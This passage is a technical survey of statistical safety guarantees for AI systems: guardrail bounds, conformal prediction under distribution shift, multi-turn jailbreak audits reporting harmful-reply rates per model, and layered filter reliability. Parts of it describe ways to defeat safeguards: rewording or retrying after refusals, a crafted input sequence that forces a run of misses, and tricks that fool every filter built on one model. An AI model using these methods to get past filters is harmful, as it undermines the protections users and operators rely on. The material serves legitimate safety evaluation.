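Z is the whole stream of observations, generated by τ, and 1 − δ is the probability that this stream isn't misleading. The bound itself limits a separate probability, that an action causes harm. The 1 − δ doesn't account for the possibility that the true theory is missing from the list.

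As in the two-level form, one probability is nested inside another, but here the inner one is for a particular action in a particular context, not an average over inputs. The outer probability covers all times at once, so the developer can check the bound after each observation without dividing δ among the checks.

The guarantee depends heavily on the prior. The developer must know a lower limit on the prior probability of a theory that nobody has identified. If 1,000 theories share the prior equally and δ is 5%, α must be below 0.00005, and with a million theories, below 0.00000005. Bengio's *Bounding the probability of harm from an AI to create a guardrail* calls this assumption a "sufficiently broad prior". A longer list of theories is more likely to include the true one, but it also includes more far-fetched theories that predict harm, so the guardrail may veto nearly everything.

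If the true theory is missing, the posterior may never settle. In an example from the paper, a coin is fair, but the only theories with any prior probability are two that bias it equally in opposite directions. The posterior swings between them forever, coming arbitrarily close to certainty in each. If only one of the theories predicted harm, a guardrail based only on the theory with the higher posterior would keep changing its decision.

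Bengio and colleagues tested the guardrails in a game small enough for exact calculation. An agent repeatedly chooses among ten actions whose average rewards depend on ten hidden yes-or-no values, so there are 1,024 theories with equal priors. An unusually high reward causes an explosion that ends the game. With α close to zero, the guardrail rejected almost every action, so the agent caused few explosions and earned little reward. With a large α, the bound was at or above the true risk more often than the theorem requires, mostly because of the safer actions. The bound was usually too low for actions with a true risk of 50%.

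Risk accumulates over repeated actions even when the bound on each action is correct. Explosions were frequent even when a guardrail was given the true theory, if it allowed actions with risks of up to 10%. A 10% risk on each of 25 actions, the game's maximum, gives a 93% chance of an explosion.

### Open environments

An engineer can list most of what matters in a warehouse aisle. But in a city or an economy, people react to the AI system, and the model may have no state that represents a harmful event. Uncertainty about the model could then be far larger than any probability calculated inside it. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) lists world models with formal guarantees as a research direction, but notes that they "remain challenging to construct".

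Dalrymple and colleagues reply that any approach to safety relies on assumptions about the world, and that a world model makes those assumptions explicit, so regulators can challenge them. This is an advantage, but some methods need far fewer assumptions. The developer of a filter mainly has to assume that later requests come from the same source as the test requests, while a model of a hospital needs an assumption for every transition.

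They also argue that if an AI system can reliably carry out complicated dangerous plans, then sufficiently accurate models of the world must be possible. This argument is weaker because a system with a harmful plan has to predict only the steps of that plan, while a verifier has to cover every way harm could happen.

Their most useful reply is that the model can include uncertainty about the world. Human behaviour is especially hard to predict, so they suggest specifying a set of possible behaviours and requiring the verifier to check them all. The robot's engineer could do this by replacing exact figures with ranges. Suppose a person comes near in at most 2% of seconds, the robot delivers in at least 5%, and at most 0.01% of stops end in a collision. There are then at most 40 collisions per million deliveries, even if the true values change from second to second within these ranges. This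 bound is 40 times the original figure, and it still fails on the wet floor, where 1% of stops end in a collision.

*Efficient and Sound Probabilistic Verification for AI Agents* (Solko-Breslin, Mudrakarta et al., 2026) applies a conservative bound of this type to software agents. An agent's security rules may depend on detectors that sometimes fail, such as one that looks for personal data. The method bounds the probability of a rule violation however the uncertain components are correlated. Suppose a leak requires two detectors to miss the same item, and each misses 1% of items. The probability of a leak is 0.01% if their errors are independent and 1% if they miss the same items, so the conservative bound has to be 1%. This bound still assumes that the two miss rates are correct.

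Runtime monitoring can catch some errors in the model after deployment. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest checking for signs that the model is inaccurate and switching to a trusted backup system when they appear, because turning off the controller of a moving car would be dangerous. They also suggest approving a system only for a limited period. If people came near the robot twice as often as expected, an hour of driving in clear aisles would usually reveal the error, with about 72 encounters instead of 36. But if a stop ended in a collision 0.002% of the time instead of 0.001%, the first sign would probably be a collision. A bound of 10⁻⁶ usually depends on such rare events, which monitoring checks less well than common ones.

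Dalrymple started a programme at ARIA, a British research funding agency, to develop these ideas. According to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page, the £59 million programme dropped its planned second phase of work on physical systems and made cybersecurity its main application. ARIA attributes the change to the rapid progress of AI, not to any failure of the method. Ammann's revised plan, *Safeguarded AI* (May 2026), says that a specification could be an upper bound on the probability of harm compared with doing nothing. The plan describes models with imprecise probabilities, which would allow for sets of distributions, as a goal not yet reached.

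Software is an easier setting because the world model may need to cover only a program's inputs and an attacker's abilities. Ammann cites formally verified components that withstood sustained attacks by testers, including in tests on a helicopter. But Dalrymple and colleagues note that attackers have broken some verified systems through physical properties of the hardware, which the proofs didn't cover.

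In 2026 LawZero, a Montreal organisation where Bengio works, presented a formal safety case for its "Scientist AI", a predictor intended to judge whether other systems' actions could cause harm and block those that could. The case concerns the risk that the predictor itself develops hidden goals. It rests on assumptions and doesn't by itself cover one-off mistakes that hidden goals didn't cause. It therefore leaves open how to correct for errors in a learned estimate of risk, a problem that Bengio and colleagues raise about their bounds. A predictor with no hidden goals could still estimate the risk of an action at 0.1% when the true risk is 20%.

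## Checking that deployment resembles the sampled distribution

While a probability calculated inside a world model depends on that model being right, one estimated from sampled inputs depends on deployment drawing its inputs from the same source as the sample. The sampling assumption can fail if the mix of users changes, the system itself changes what people send, someone chooses inputs deliberately, or the developer runs the system with different settings. All of these can happen after the test, so its results can't be used to detect them.

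### A change in the mix of inputs

Suppose a filter misses 0.05% of harmful requests in English and 2% of those in a second language. If 1% of the harmful requests are in the second language during testing, the overall miss rate is about 0.07%, and a claim of "at most 0.1%" is true. If that share later rises to 10%, the miss rate rises to about 0.25% and the claim is false, even though the filter is the same.

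If no kind of input is more than M times as common in deployment as in the tested source, the failure rate in deployment is at most M times the rate in the tested source, because each kind of failing input is at most M times as common. In the example M is 10, so a developer who had shown a miss rate of at most 0.1% on the tested source could still claim a rate of at most 1% in deployment. The developer doesn't need to know which inputs fail to use this bound, but does have to justify the value of M.

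Statisticians call this kind of change covariate shift. The mix of inputs changes, but the relation between an input and its correct answer stays the same. That relation can also change, for example when people start using an ordinary word as code for a drug. Some text that was harmless last year is then harmful now, and adjusting the mix of old test requests can't correct for that.

### Reweighting the calibration data

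*Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift* (Tibshirani, Barber and colleagues, 2019) adapts conformal prediction to a known covariate shift. Each calibration example gets a weight w(x), which is how common its input x is in deployment divided by how common it is in calibration. The threshold is then set so that examples scoring at or below it carry a share 1 − α of the total weight, rather than making up a share 1 − α of the examples. The total includes the new input's weight, which is assigned to an infinite score because its true score is unknown.

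Angelopoulos and colleagues illustrate the method with two groups whose shares change. Suppose 900 of a clinic's 1,000 calibration patients are under 65. The ordinary ranges are right for 94% of the younger patients and 54% of the older ones, or 90% overall. At a second clinic, where half the patients are 65 or older, the same ranges are right for only 74%. Reweighting gives each younger patient a weight of 0.56 and each older patient a weight of 5, so each group has half the total weight. The older patients' high scores then raise the threshold enough to bring average coverage at the second clinic to at least 90%.

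The proof changes only one step of the argument from ranks, and the guarantee is still joint. With exchangeable data, if we see the n + 1 examples in no particular order, each is equally likely to be the new one. Under covariate shift, the chances are proportional to the weights, so any given older patient is nine times as likely to be the new one as any given younger patient.

Reweighting reduces the effective sample size. A common formula for it, (Σw)²/Σw², gives 360 for this example instead of 1,000, so coverage varies between calibration sets roughly as it would with 360 patients. If the new input is of a kind that was very rare in calibration, the method returns every possible answer, which is useless but not misleading. With α = 10% and calibration weights that add up to 1,000, this happens when the new input's weight is above about 111.

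Tibshirani and colleagues tested the method on 1,503 measurements of noise from aircraft wing sections, with a 90% coverage target and 5,000 random splits of the data. Ordinary conformal prediction covered 90.2% of unshifted test cases but only 82.2% after they resampled the test data to simulate a shift. With the true weights, coverage was 90.8%. They also estimated the weights by training a classifier to distinguish calibration inputs from deployment inputs. If the classifier gives probability p that an input x came from deployment, the estimated weight is p/(1 − p). Coverage with these weights averaged 91.0%.

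Estimating the weights requires only unlabelled deployment inputs, which most operators already have. The classifier also provides a check for shift. If it can't identify which of the two sources fresh inputs came from, the mix probably hasn't changed much, although a small group could have grown unnoticed. It can't detect a change in the correct answers, because it uses only the inputs.

The guarantee requires that the relation between inputs and answers is unchanged, that every input that occurs in deployment could have occurred in calibration, and that the weights are correct. Correct weights are hard to get for text. They were easier to estimate for the wing data, which had only five features and a simulated shift of exactly the form that one of the two classifiers assumes. Tibshirani and colleagues say that the weights, which are ratios of an input's probability in deployment to its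 probability in calibration, are difficult to estimate for inputs with many features. They suggest using a simpler variable if that variable alone accounts for the change. For example, if only the shares of different languages have changed, a developer can weight requests by language without modeling the text.

### Inputs that depend on the system

Ordinary reweighting also assumes that the deployment distribution doesn't depend on the calibration data. *Conformal Validity Guarantees Exist for Any Data Distribution* (2024) contrasts this with "feedback covariate shift", where the deployment distribution does depend on that data. For example, a laboratory might use a model fitted to earlier molecules to choose which molecules to make next. A weighted method can give valid coverage for one step of this process, but the weights have to describe how the data led to the choice. A laboratory can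 work this out if it chooses by a fixed rule, but a chatbot developer doesn't know how users will react to the chatbot.

Users of a filter, for example, may reword a request after a refusal. Suppose the filter misses 0.1% of harmful requests on the first attempt and 1% of reworded ones, and half of the people it refuses try again once. Every 1,000 first attempts then lead to about 500 rewordings, and the filter misses about six of the 1,500 requests. That is a miss rate of 0.4%, four times the rate measured in testing. No sample collected before launch could have included the rewordings, because the filter's refusals caused them.

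The developer can test again on traffic from after the launch, but each new threshold may change the traffic again. The study of predictions that affect what they predict is called performative prediction. According to *Performative Risk Control* (2025), nobody had yet worked on risk control in this setting. *Conformal Prediction at Performative Equilibrium* (2026) also addresses the problem.

### Inputs that someone chooses

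An average failure rate over random inputs gives no protection against someone who chooses the inputs. If a filter misses 0.1% of harmful requests, a person trying requests from the tested source will need about 1,000 attempts on average to find one that gets through. If the filter always treats the same text the same way, they can then keep sending that request and succeed every time. The 0.1% is still correct for the tested source, but no value of M limits the failure rate in deployment, because the attacker can make one failing input as common as they like.

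A guarantee that covers every input in a set doesn't have this weakness. For example, a randomized smoothing certificate holds for any perturbation within the certified radius, including one an attacker chooses.

Such sets are harder to define for language models, because a harmful request doesn't have to resemble any particular harmless one. Wang, Chaudhary and colleagues (2025) argue in *How Catastrophic is Your LLM?* that perturbation methods don't naturally apply to attacks through prompts. They also argue that in a large enough space of conversations, every language model will give a catastrophic reply to at least one. If so, the claim "no conversation causes a failure" is false for every model and can't be used to compare them. They therefore measure how often failures occur, which requires a distribution of conversations.

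### Distributions that the auditor designs

Wang and colleagues presented their method, C3LLM, at the International Conference on Learning Representations in 2026. They used 68 scenarios, 28 about chemical and biological harm and 40 about cybercrime, and built a set of 100 related questions for each. They defined four distributions over sequences of these questions. One samples questions at random and sometimes adds a known jailbreak text, two follow chains of related questions, and one adapts to the model's refusals.

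For each scenario and distribution, a program draws 50 independent conversations and another language model, GPT-4o, judges the replies. The exact binomial method turns the number of conversations with a harmful reply into a two-sided interval. For a fixed model and a designed distribution D, the guarantee is

P_S[the interval contains r] ≥ 95%, where r = P_D[a conversation contains at least one reply judged harmful],

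and S is the sample of 50 conversations. The conversations are independent and come from the stated distribution because a computer draws them. An auditor can therefore be sure of the assumption that is hardest to check for real users.

The table shows the lowest and highest results across the four distributions. Each entry gives the median lower limit and median upper limit over all scenarios in the category.

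| Model | Chemical and biological, lowest | Chemical and biological, highest | Cybercrime, lowest | Cybercrime, highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nova Premier | 0.1–10.6% | 1.3–16.5% | 0.0–7.1% | 0.1–10.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.1–10.6% | 0.1–10.6% | 2.8–20.5% | 19.5–46.7% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 2.8–20.5% | 10.1–33.7% | 8.6–31.4% | 31.8–60.7% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 11.6–35.9% | 21.2–48.8% | 26.4–54.8% | 43.2–71.8% |
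| Mistral Large | 31.8–60.7% | 55.4–82.1% | 40.3–69.1% | 65.2–89.2% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 21.2–48.8% | 55.4–82.1% | 47.2–75.3% | 72.1–93.5% |

These models date from 2024 and 2025, so the figures don't describe current systems. The intervals are wide because 50 conversations is a small sample, and even a model with no harmful replies gets an upper limit of 7.1%. The medians are not themselves 95% intervals, since each one summarizes the limits from 28 or 40 scenarios.

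The estimated risk depends heavily on the choice of distribution. For Claude Sonnet 4 on cybercrime, the typical interval is 2.8–20.5% under random questions with jailbreak text and 19.5–46.7% under the adaptive distribution. For DeepSeek-R1, by contrast, random questions with jailbreak text gave the highest risk. A statement such as "this model's risk is 20%" therefore means little unless the distribution is specified, and an auditor who wants a low or high figure can to some extent get one by choosing the distribution.

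Wang and colleagues compared their lower limits with the success rates of simpler tests. For DeepSeek-R1 on cybercrime, the lower limit was more than five percentage points above the success rate of single questions in 157 of 160 cases, but above that of fixed multi-turn conversations in only 22 of the 160. Much of the difference from single questions therefore seems to come from using conversations, whether or not the auditor samples them.

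We can infer more about real attackers from the lower limit than from the upper limit. If the lower limit is 72%, anyone who can follow the same sampling procedure will get a harmful reply in at least 72% of conversations, barring mistakes by the judge and the 5% chance that the interval is wrong. A more skilled attacker can presumably do at least as well. An upper limit of 7.1% doesn't cap a real attacker's success rate, because the attacker can use a different procedure.

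Neither limit applies to ordinary users, who rarely have conversations like these. Suppose one real conversation in 10,000 resembled those in the designed distribution, and 80% of these produced a harmful reply. Then 0.008% of all conversations would be of this kind and produce a harmful reply. The audit provides only the 80%, so the developer has to estimate the one in 10,000 from real traffic.

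Wang and colleagues also say that an interval of 40–60% means at least 40% of the possible sequences can cause a catastrophic reply. That is right if all sequences are equally likely. If some are more likely than others, a few common sequences could account for most of the 40%.

### The same model served with different settings

Sometimes the operator changes how the model runs while the users and the model stay the same. Doula and Mühlhäuser (2026), in *Auditing Conformal Prediction for Language Models Under Inference-Time Model Shift*, studied two common settings, quantization and temperature. Quantization stores the model's numbers with fewer bits, which saves memory and slightly changes its calculations. Lowering the temperature makes the model's probabilities favour its top choices more strongly.

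A model's answers to a question with four options show why temperature affects coverage:

| Option | Temperature 2 | Temperature 1 | Temperature 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 43% | 60% | 83% |
| B | 28% | 25% | 14% |
| C | 17% | 10% | 2% |
| D | 12% | 5% | 1% |

Changing the temperature never changes the order of the options, but it changes their probabilities, and a conformal threshold applies to the probabilities. Suppose calibration at temperature 2 gives a threshold that admits every option with a probability of at least 15%. The set is A, B and C at that temperature, but only A at temperature 0.5. If the right answer is C, lowering the temperature turns a success into a failure, because the set no longer contains C.

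Doula and Mühlhäuser tested eight small models (roughly 1.5 to 7 billion parameters) on four benchmarks with fixed lists of answers. They combined three levels of quantization (16, 8 and 4 bits) with four temperatures (0.5, 1, 1.5 and 2), giving twelve settings. They targeted 90% coverage and averaged the results over three random splits. In the main test, they ran every model at 4 bits and temperature 0.5, and calibrated it under each of the twelve settings. The figures below are averages over the eight models.

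| Benchmark | Calibrated under the same setting | Average of the 11 other settings | Worst other setting |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro (exam questions) | 90.2% | 63.9% | 50.8% |
| CommonsenseQA (everyday reasoning) | 91.2% | 82.7% | 78.9% |
| DBpedia-14 (topic classification) | 90.1% | 86.3% | 82.7% |
| MobileActions (choosing a phone function) | 90.1% | 89.7% | 88.2% |

The last column averages each model's own worst case. The lowest figure for any one model was 44.3%, for a small version of DeepSeek-R1 on MMLU-Pro. Random variation in the calibration sample can't explain such drops, because with the 2,500 calibration questions used for MMLU-Pro, coverage would normally vary by about 0.6 percentage points.

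The effect differed greatly between models. When Doula and Mühlhäuser kept 4-bit quantization and averaged over the four deployment temperatures, worst-case coverage on DBpedia-14 was 89% for Mistral-7B and 22% for Qwen2.5-7B. They don't offer a theory that predicts which models will fail. But Qwen's worst-case sets contained 0.22 labels on average, so at least 78% of them were empty, which suggests that its threshold was too strict. A model that is nearly always right gives the correct label a probability close to 100% at a low temperature, so calibrating at that temperature sets a very strict threshold. At a higher temperature, even the correct label may fall short of it.

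They conclude that changing either temperature or quantization is enough to cause failures. Their averages are weaker evidence for this, because the calibration settings included can differ from the deployment setting in both. The results do show that the problem isn't limited to 4-bit models. At temperature 0.5, coverage on MMLU-Pro under mismatched calibration averaged about 65% over the three quantization levels.

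An operator who knows the deployment setting can fix this by calibrating under that setting and recalibrating whenever it changes. Calibrating on mixed data from all twelve settings guarantees average coverage over the same mixture, but coverage in a single setting can still be low. It was only 68.6% on MMLU-Pro at 4 bits and temperature 0.5.

Doula and Mühlhäuser's max-threshold method guarantees coverage for each setting on a list, but not for settings outside it. The developer calculates a separate threshold for each setting and uses the largest. Raising a threshold can only add labels to a prediction set, so each setting keeps at least the 90% coverage that its own threshold gives. The developer therefore doesn't have to divide α by twelve.

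In the main test, using the largest threshold restored average coverage to between 91% and 92% on all four benchmarks. The drawback is larger prediction sets, which is clearer across several deployment temperatures because the threshold is much higher than necessary for most of them. For 4-bit models, the average MMLU-Pro set across the four temperatures grew from 7.1 answers to 8.9, out of at most ten. On DBpedia-14, the sets for Gemma-2-2B grew from 3.5 labels to 12, out of 14. A second method, which tries to infer the setting from the model's output, gave even larger sets on MMLU-Pro.

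The audit covers only small models and tasks with fixed answers, so the size of the effect may differ for a large chatbot. The requirement to match the settings applies to any conformal method whose scores come from the model's output. A developer who publishes such a guarantee should state the settings with it.

### A long-run average without random inputs

Reweighting requires the developer to know how deployment differs from calibration. Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, instead adjust the size of the prediction sets after each result. Their method works with a changing failure level α_t, which starts at the target α. After each prediction it applies the rule

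α_{t+1} = α_t + γ(α − err_t),

where err_t is 1 if the set missed the right answer and 0 otherwise. Gibbs and Candès use a step size γ of 0.005. With a 10% target, each miss lowers α_t by 0.0045, which makes the next set larger, and each success raises it by 0.0005. Nine successes therefore cancel one miss.

They prove that after T predictions the observed miss rate differs from α by at most

(max{α₁, 1 − α₁} + γ) / (Tγ).

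With these numbers, the limit is 181/T, or 1.8 percentage points after 10,000 predictions. The proof only requires α_t to stay between −γ and 1 + γ. If α_t falls below zero, the set contains every possible answer, so the next prediction can't miss and α_t rises. If it goes above one, the set is empty, so the next prediction must miss and α_t falls. The total change in α_t is γ times the difference between the expected and actual number of misses, so that difference is limited too. The limit is tighter when there are too many misses. If α_t starts at 10%, the actual number can never exceed the expected number by more than 21.

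This result holds for every sequence of inputs, including one that an attacker chooses. It involves no random draw, so it has no ε or δ, and it limits an average over time. Gibbs and Candès tested the method on stock prices by predicting each day's volatility and measuring coverage over windows of about two years. For Fannie Mae shares during the 2008 financial crisis, coverage fell far below 90% with ordinary conformal ranges. With adaptive ranges, it stayed about as close to 90% as it would if each day's range had an independent 10% chance of missing.

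Misses can still cluster in a short period when the long-run average is within its limit. Suppose an attacker sends 1,800 easy inputs whose prediction sets all contain the correct answer. This raises α_t from 0.1 to 1, and the sets become very small. The attacker can then cause 223 misses in a row before α_t falls below zero. The miss rate over all 2,023 predictions is 11%, within the proven limit, but everyone who relied on the last 223 got a wrong set. *Conformal Inference for Online Prediction with Arbitrary Distribution Shifts* (2022), a later paper on the method, bounds short-term coverage under the added assumption that coverage changes smoothly with α_t.

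Strictly controlling the average miss rate also has a drawback when the inputs are independent draws from one distribution. With a true miss rate of 10%, the number of misses in 10,000 predictions has a standard deviation of 30, so a method that never allows more than 21 extra misses has to compensate for chance runs of misses by making its sets too large for a while.

Gui, Barber and Ma (2026), in *The cost of enforcing long-run coverage*, calculated how strictly the miss rate can be controlled without this loss of accuracy. They require the observed miss rate to stay within κT^(−β) of the target on every sequence, where κ is a constant and a larger β means stricter control. A method can meet this requirement and still, if the data turn out to be independent, keep its coverage at each moment about as accurate as split conformal prediction does, but only if β is at most 1/2. The fixed-step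 rule has β = 1, the strictest case. Their own method uses split conformal prediction and overrides it only when the running count of misses would otherwise leave the permitted range.

Adaptive methods also need the right answer after each prediction. A trader learns each day's volatility when the day is over, but the operator of a filter usually doesn't find out which of the requests it allowed were harmful. The operator could have people check a random sample of all requests and adjust the filter after each check. The long-run limit would then apply only to the checked requests, and extending it to the rest would again depend on the sample having been drawn at random.

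## From failures per query to failures per deployment

Even if deployment inputs come from the tested source, an operator can't work out how many failures to expect from the failure rate per query alone. The number also depends on how many times the system is used, and on whether a given risk arises at every use or only once.

### Counting uses

A use is one occasion on which the certified event could fail. The filter that stopped all 3,000 test requests has a 0.1% bound on the share of harmful requests it misses, so only harmful requests count as uses. If a service handles a million requests a day and one in 1,000 is harmful, the filter has 1,000 uses a day and at most about one expected miss. The service would take almost three years to receive a million harmful requests. Over that many, the test result is consistent with anything from zero to about 1,000 expected misses.

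The expected number of failures is the number of uses times the failure rate. Broadwater uses this formula to turn test results into incidents per 100,000 responses, again assuming that responses are independent. The formula doesn't need that assumption, because expected numbers add up whether or not the failures are related. It only requires the average failure rate to stay the same. Independence affects how far the actual number of failures may be from the expected number.

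The count also depends on the definition of a failure. On Broadwater's safety prompts, the small open model Gemma 3N E4B would produce 5,361 harmful responses per 100,000, and GPT-OSS-20B would produce 1,262. If answers that should have been refusals also count, the figures rise to 19,504 and 1,715, and the ratio between them rises from about 4 to 11. Counting incoherent answers as well raises GPT-OSS's figure to 7,821 and leaves Gemma's unchanged. These rates all come from safety benchmark prompts, so an operator can't multiply them by the volume of ordinary traffic to estimate failures in a deployment.

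### The chance of at least one failure

For some harms, one failure is already too many. If each use fails independently with probability p, n uses all succeed with probability (1 − p)^n, just as in a test without failures. Therefore

P[at least one failure in n uses] = 1 − (1 − p)^n.

| Failure rate per use | 1,000 uses | 1 million uses | 1 billion uses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁻³ | 63% | practically 100% | practically 100% |
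| 10⁻⁶ | 0.1% | 63% | practically 100% |
| 10⁻⁹ | 0.0001% | 0.1% | 63% |

The chance of at least one failure is about np when np is far below 1. It is 63% when np equals 1, and it quickly approaches 100% as np grows further.

To keep the chance of any failure in a million uses below 5%, the failure rate has to be below about 5 × 10⁻⁸. By the bound for a test without failures, showing this at 95% confidence takes about 58 million independent trials, 58 times the number of uses in the deployment.

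### Chances taken once and chances taken at every use

In split conformal prediction, the developer draws the calibration set once and uses the resulting threshold for every later prediction. In *Universal distribution of the empirical coverage in split conformal prediction*, Marques (2023) points out that this makes the later successes and failures dependent, even if all the examples are independent. He derives the exact distribution of the number of successes in any batch of predictions.

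With nine calibration examples and a 90% target, the threshold is the highest of the nine scores. The next m prediction sets all contain the right answer if the highest of the 9 + m scores is one of the original nine, which has probability 9/(9 + m). For 100 predictions, this is 8.3%. It would be 0.003% if the predictions were independent, but they all share the same threshold. If the first prediction misses, the next one misses with probability 2/11, or 18%, instead of 10%, because the first miss is evidence that the threshold is too low.

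A larger calibration set reduces the chance that coverage will fall well below the target, which *Conformal Prediction via Transported Beta Laws* (2026) calls a "bad calibration event". According to Marques, 128 examples are enough for a 95% probability that coverage is within five percentage points of a 90% target, while getting within one point with the same probability takes 3,448.

Added noise and new inputs work differently, because the system draws them again at every use. For example, an image filter that uses randomized smoothing might face a million prohibited pictures. The developer draws a calibration set of 3,000 prohibited pictures and sets the blocking threshold so that the smoothed classifier blocks them all. In deployment, the filter runs PREDICT on each new picture. If PREDICT abstains, the filter sends the picture to a human reviewer, and this doesn't count as a miss. The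 developer sets PREDICT's error probability at 10⁻⁹.

| Draw | How often | Limit | Effect over a million prohibited pictures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calibration set | Once | 5% chance that it is misleading | 5% chance that the limit on misses is wrong |
| New picture | Every use | 0.1% chance of a miss, if the calibration set isn't misleading | Up to 1,000 expected misses |
| Smoothing noise | Every use | 10⁻⁹ chance of a wrong answer | Up to 0.001 expected errors |

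The resulting claim is that, with probability at least 95% over the draw of the calibration set, the expected number of misses among a million prohibited pictures from the same source is at most about 1,000. The noise used during calibration could also mislead the developer, but at 10⁻⁹ per picture it adds at most three in a million to the one-time error probability. The total stays below 5%, because the error probability for 3,000 pictures is 4.97% before the noise is included.

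A claim about the actual number of misses must also allow for chance in deployment. If the true miss rate is 0.1% and the pictures are independent, the probability of more than 1,100 misses is below 0.1%. The probability that noise causes any error in the million uses is also at most 0.1%. Adding these to the 5% gives 5.2%, so the developer can claim at most 1,100 misses with probability at least 94.8% over all three draws.

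An error probability of 0.1% for PREDICT would have allowed another 1,000 expected misses across the million pictures. Reducing it to 10⁻⁹ sends more pictures to reviewers, because PREDICT then needs a vote of at least 81 to 19 among 100 noisy copies, instead of 67 to 33. The 5% chance of an unlucky calibration doesn't grow with the number of pictures, but after an unlucky calibration, all million pictures go through a filter that may be worse than claimed.

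### When failures are related

The formula 1 − (1 − p)^n requires independent uses. The union bound doesn't. It states that the probability of at least one failure is no more than the sum of the separate failure probabilities:

P[at least one failure] ≤ p₁ + p₂ + … + pₙ.

Suppose each of 1,000 uses has a 0.1% chance of failing. The chance of at least one failure is 0.1% if they all fail together or not at all, about 63% if they fail independently, and 100% if no two can fail together. The expected number of failures is one in every case. The union bound, which adds the per-use probabilities, gives an unhelpful upper limit of 100% here, but it is much more useful when the sum is small. For a million uses at 10⁻⁹ each, the chance of any failure is at most 0.1%, however the failures are related.

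### Contracts between layers of an agent

An AI agent's safety can depend on several components all working. *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required* (Bensalem, Dong and colleagues, 2026) proposes giving each component a contract. If the contract's assumption holds, the component provides its guarantee with a stated probability, and that guarantee serves as the next component's assumption.

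Their example is a care-home robot that a language model directs. A caregiver asks it to visit three rooms and bring water where needed. The first layer checks the plan against the request and the home's rules. The second checks that the surroundings are ones in which the robot may operate, and blocks a visit to a room where a clinical procedure is under way. The third controls the robot's movements, for example by limiting the force of its arm. The task is safe only if all three guarantees hold. By the chain rule of probability,

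P[all three hold] = P[first] × P[second, given the first] × P[third, given the first two].

This formula is exact and doesn't assume independence. Bensalem and colleagues illustrate it with assumed success rates:

| Calculation | Rates used | Probability that the task is safe |
|---|---|---|
| Union bound | 95%, 90%, 92% | At least 77.0% |
| Multiplication, assuming independence | 95%, 90%, 92% | 78.7% |
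| Chain rule | 95%, 94%, 96% | 85.7% |

The chain rule gives a better result here than simple multiplication because the paper assumes that plans which pass the first layer are easier for the later layers. In another system, the plans that pass might be harder, and simple multiplication would then overstate safety. The formula that the paper presents as a lower bound, which adds back the probability of a joint failure for each pair of layers, is an upper bound. It gives 83.0% in the paper's example, while the paper's exact calculation from the same figures gives 82.6%.

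Strong layers can't make up for a weak one. If the second layer's success rate drops to 75%, the union bound falls to 62%, and raising the other two rates to 99% brings it back only to 73%. The 85.7% is a rate for one task, so if tasks are independent, the chance that ten in a row are safe is about 21%.

The chain rule needs conditional rates, so testers have to measure the later layers on plans that passed the earlier ones. Each measured rate also has its own δ. With three 95% bounds, the union bound gives the developer only 85% confidence that all three are true. Bensalem and colleagues acknowledge that the steps of an agent's work depend on one another, which rules out the standard bounds for independent trials. They also acknowledge that developers must measure the rates again whenever they change the model.

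### Backups with a shared weakness

Multiplying failure probabilities is riskier for backups, where harm occurs only if every safeguard fails. Suppose a developer puts three filters in a row and each misses 1% of harmful requests. If their misses are independent, a harmful request gets past all three with probability 0.01³, or one in a million.

Now suppose the filters use the same language model, and 0.5% of harmful requests contain a trick that fools this model every time. On all other requests, each filter independently misses about 0.5%. Each filter's overall miss rate is still 1%, so testing the filters separately reveals no difference. But all three now miss about 0.5% of requests together, so a million harmful requests would produce about 5,000 joint misses instead of the one expected from multiplying the miss rates. Without information about joint failures, the developer can claim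 only that all three filters miss at most 1% of harmful requests together, as with the two detectors for personal data.

The robot example has the same problem. Its layers have failure rates of 5%, 10% and 8%. If they failed independently, all three would fail together 0.04% of the time, but Bensalem and colleagues assume a 0.4% chance. If the layers were backups for one another, assuming independence would understate the risk by a factor of ten. When all the layers have to work, assuming independence overstates the risk, because a shared cause concentrates the failures in fewer tasks.

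Watts and Sokol, in *A Voter-Based Stochastic Rejection-Method Framework for Asymptotically Safe Language Model Outputs*, measured a mild form of this dependence. In their system, several copies of a language model vote on an answer, and if too few approve, another copy writes a new one. One test used a customer service bot under attack from someone trying to obtain a password. A calculation that gave every bad answer the same chance of approval predicted that 2.2% of the released answers would be unsafe. The actual figure was 3.2% (95% interval 2.3% to 4.5%). Some bad answers convince voters more often than others, so the votes on one answer are related. A second calculation, which allowed for this, predicted 4.2%. In the other test, a mathematics problem, the first calculation was almost exactly right.

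Watts and Sokol also estimate that enough checkers could reduce the failure rate to one in a trillion. This requires some safe answer to have a higher approval rate than every unsafe one, which they admit nobody can guarantee when there are so many possible answers. Their password data contained only 11 bad answers, far too few to rule out a rare bad answer that convinces most checkers.

### New queries and retries of the same query

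A thousand users with different requests pose a different risk from one user who sends the same request a thousand times. The two models described earlier both have an average failure rate of 0.1%, but one always fails on the same prompts while the other fails at random. With 1,000 new random prompts, each model has a 63% chance of giving at least one harmful answer. If someone instead picks one random prompt and sends it 1,000 times, the chance is still 63% for the model that fails at random, but only 0.1% for the other.

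In general, if a query fails with probability p at each independent try, k tries produce at least one failure with probability 1 − (1 − p)^k. When p differs between queries, the average over queries is

1 − E[(1 − p)^k],

as *More Bang for the Buck* (2026) writes it for problem-solving. This is never higher than the result of putting the average p into the ordinary formula. Suppose p is spread evenly between 0 and 0.2%, so that the average is 0.1%. After 10,000 tries each, about 5% of the queries have still never failed. If every query had the average rate, only about 0.005% would remain.

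Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, found this pattern in data from repeated attempts to make models answer 159 harmful prompts. For each prompt, the chance that every attempt had failed shrank exponentially with the number of attempts. For most models, the average of this chance across prompts shrank much more slowly, roughly in proportion to a power of the number of attempts, because a few prompts had extremely low success rates per attempt and accounted for most of the remaining failures. Llama 3 8B was an exception because the attack succeeded on every prompt within the permitted number of attempts.

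So a safety team can't work out the effect of retries from an average failure rate. It has to send each test prompt many times and report how the failure rate varies between prompts. The slower average growth doesn't protect a user or operator if the attacker cares about a prompt on which the model fails often. An attacker who would accept a harmful answer to any prompt can also switch prompts after each refusal, which gives a 63% chance of success in 1,000 tries against either of the two models.

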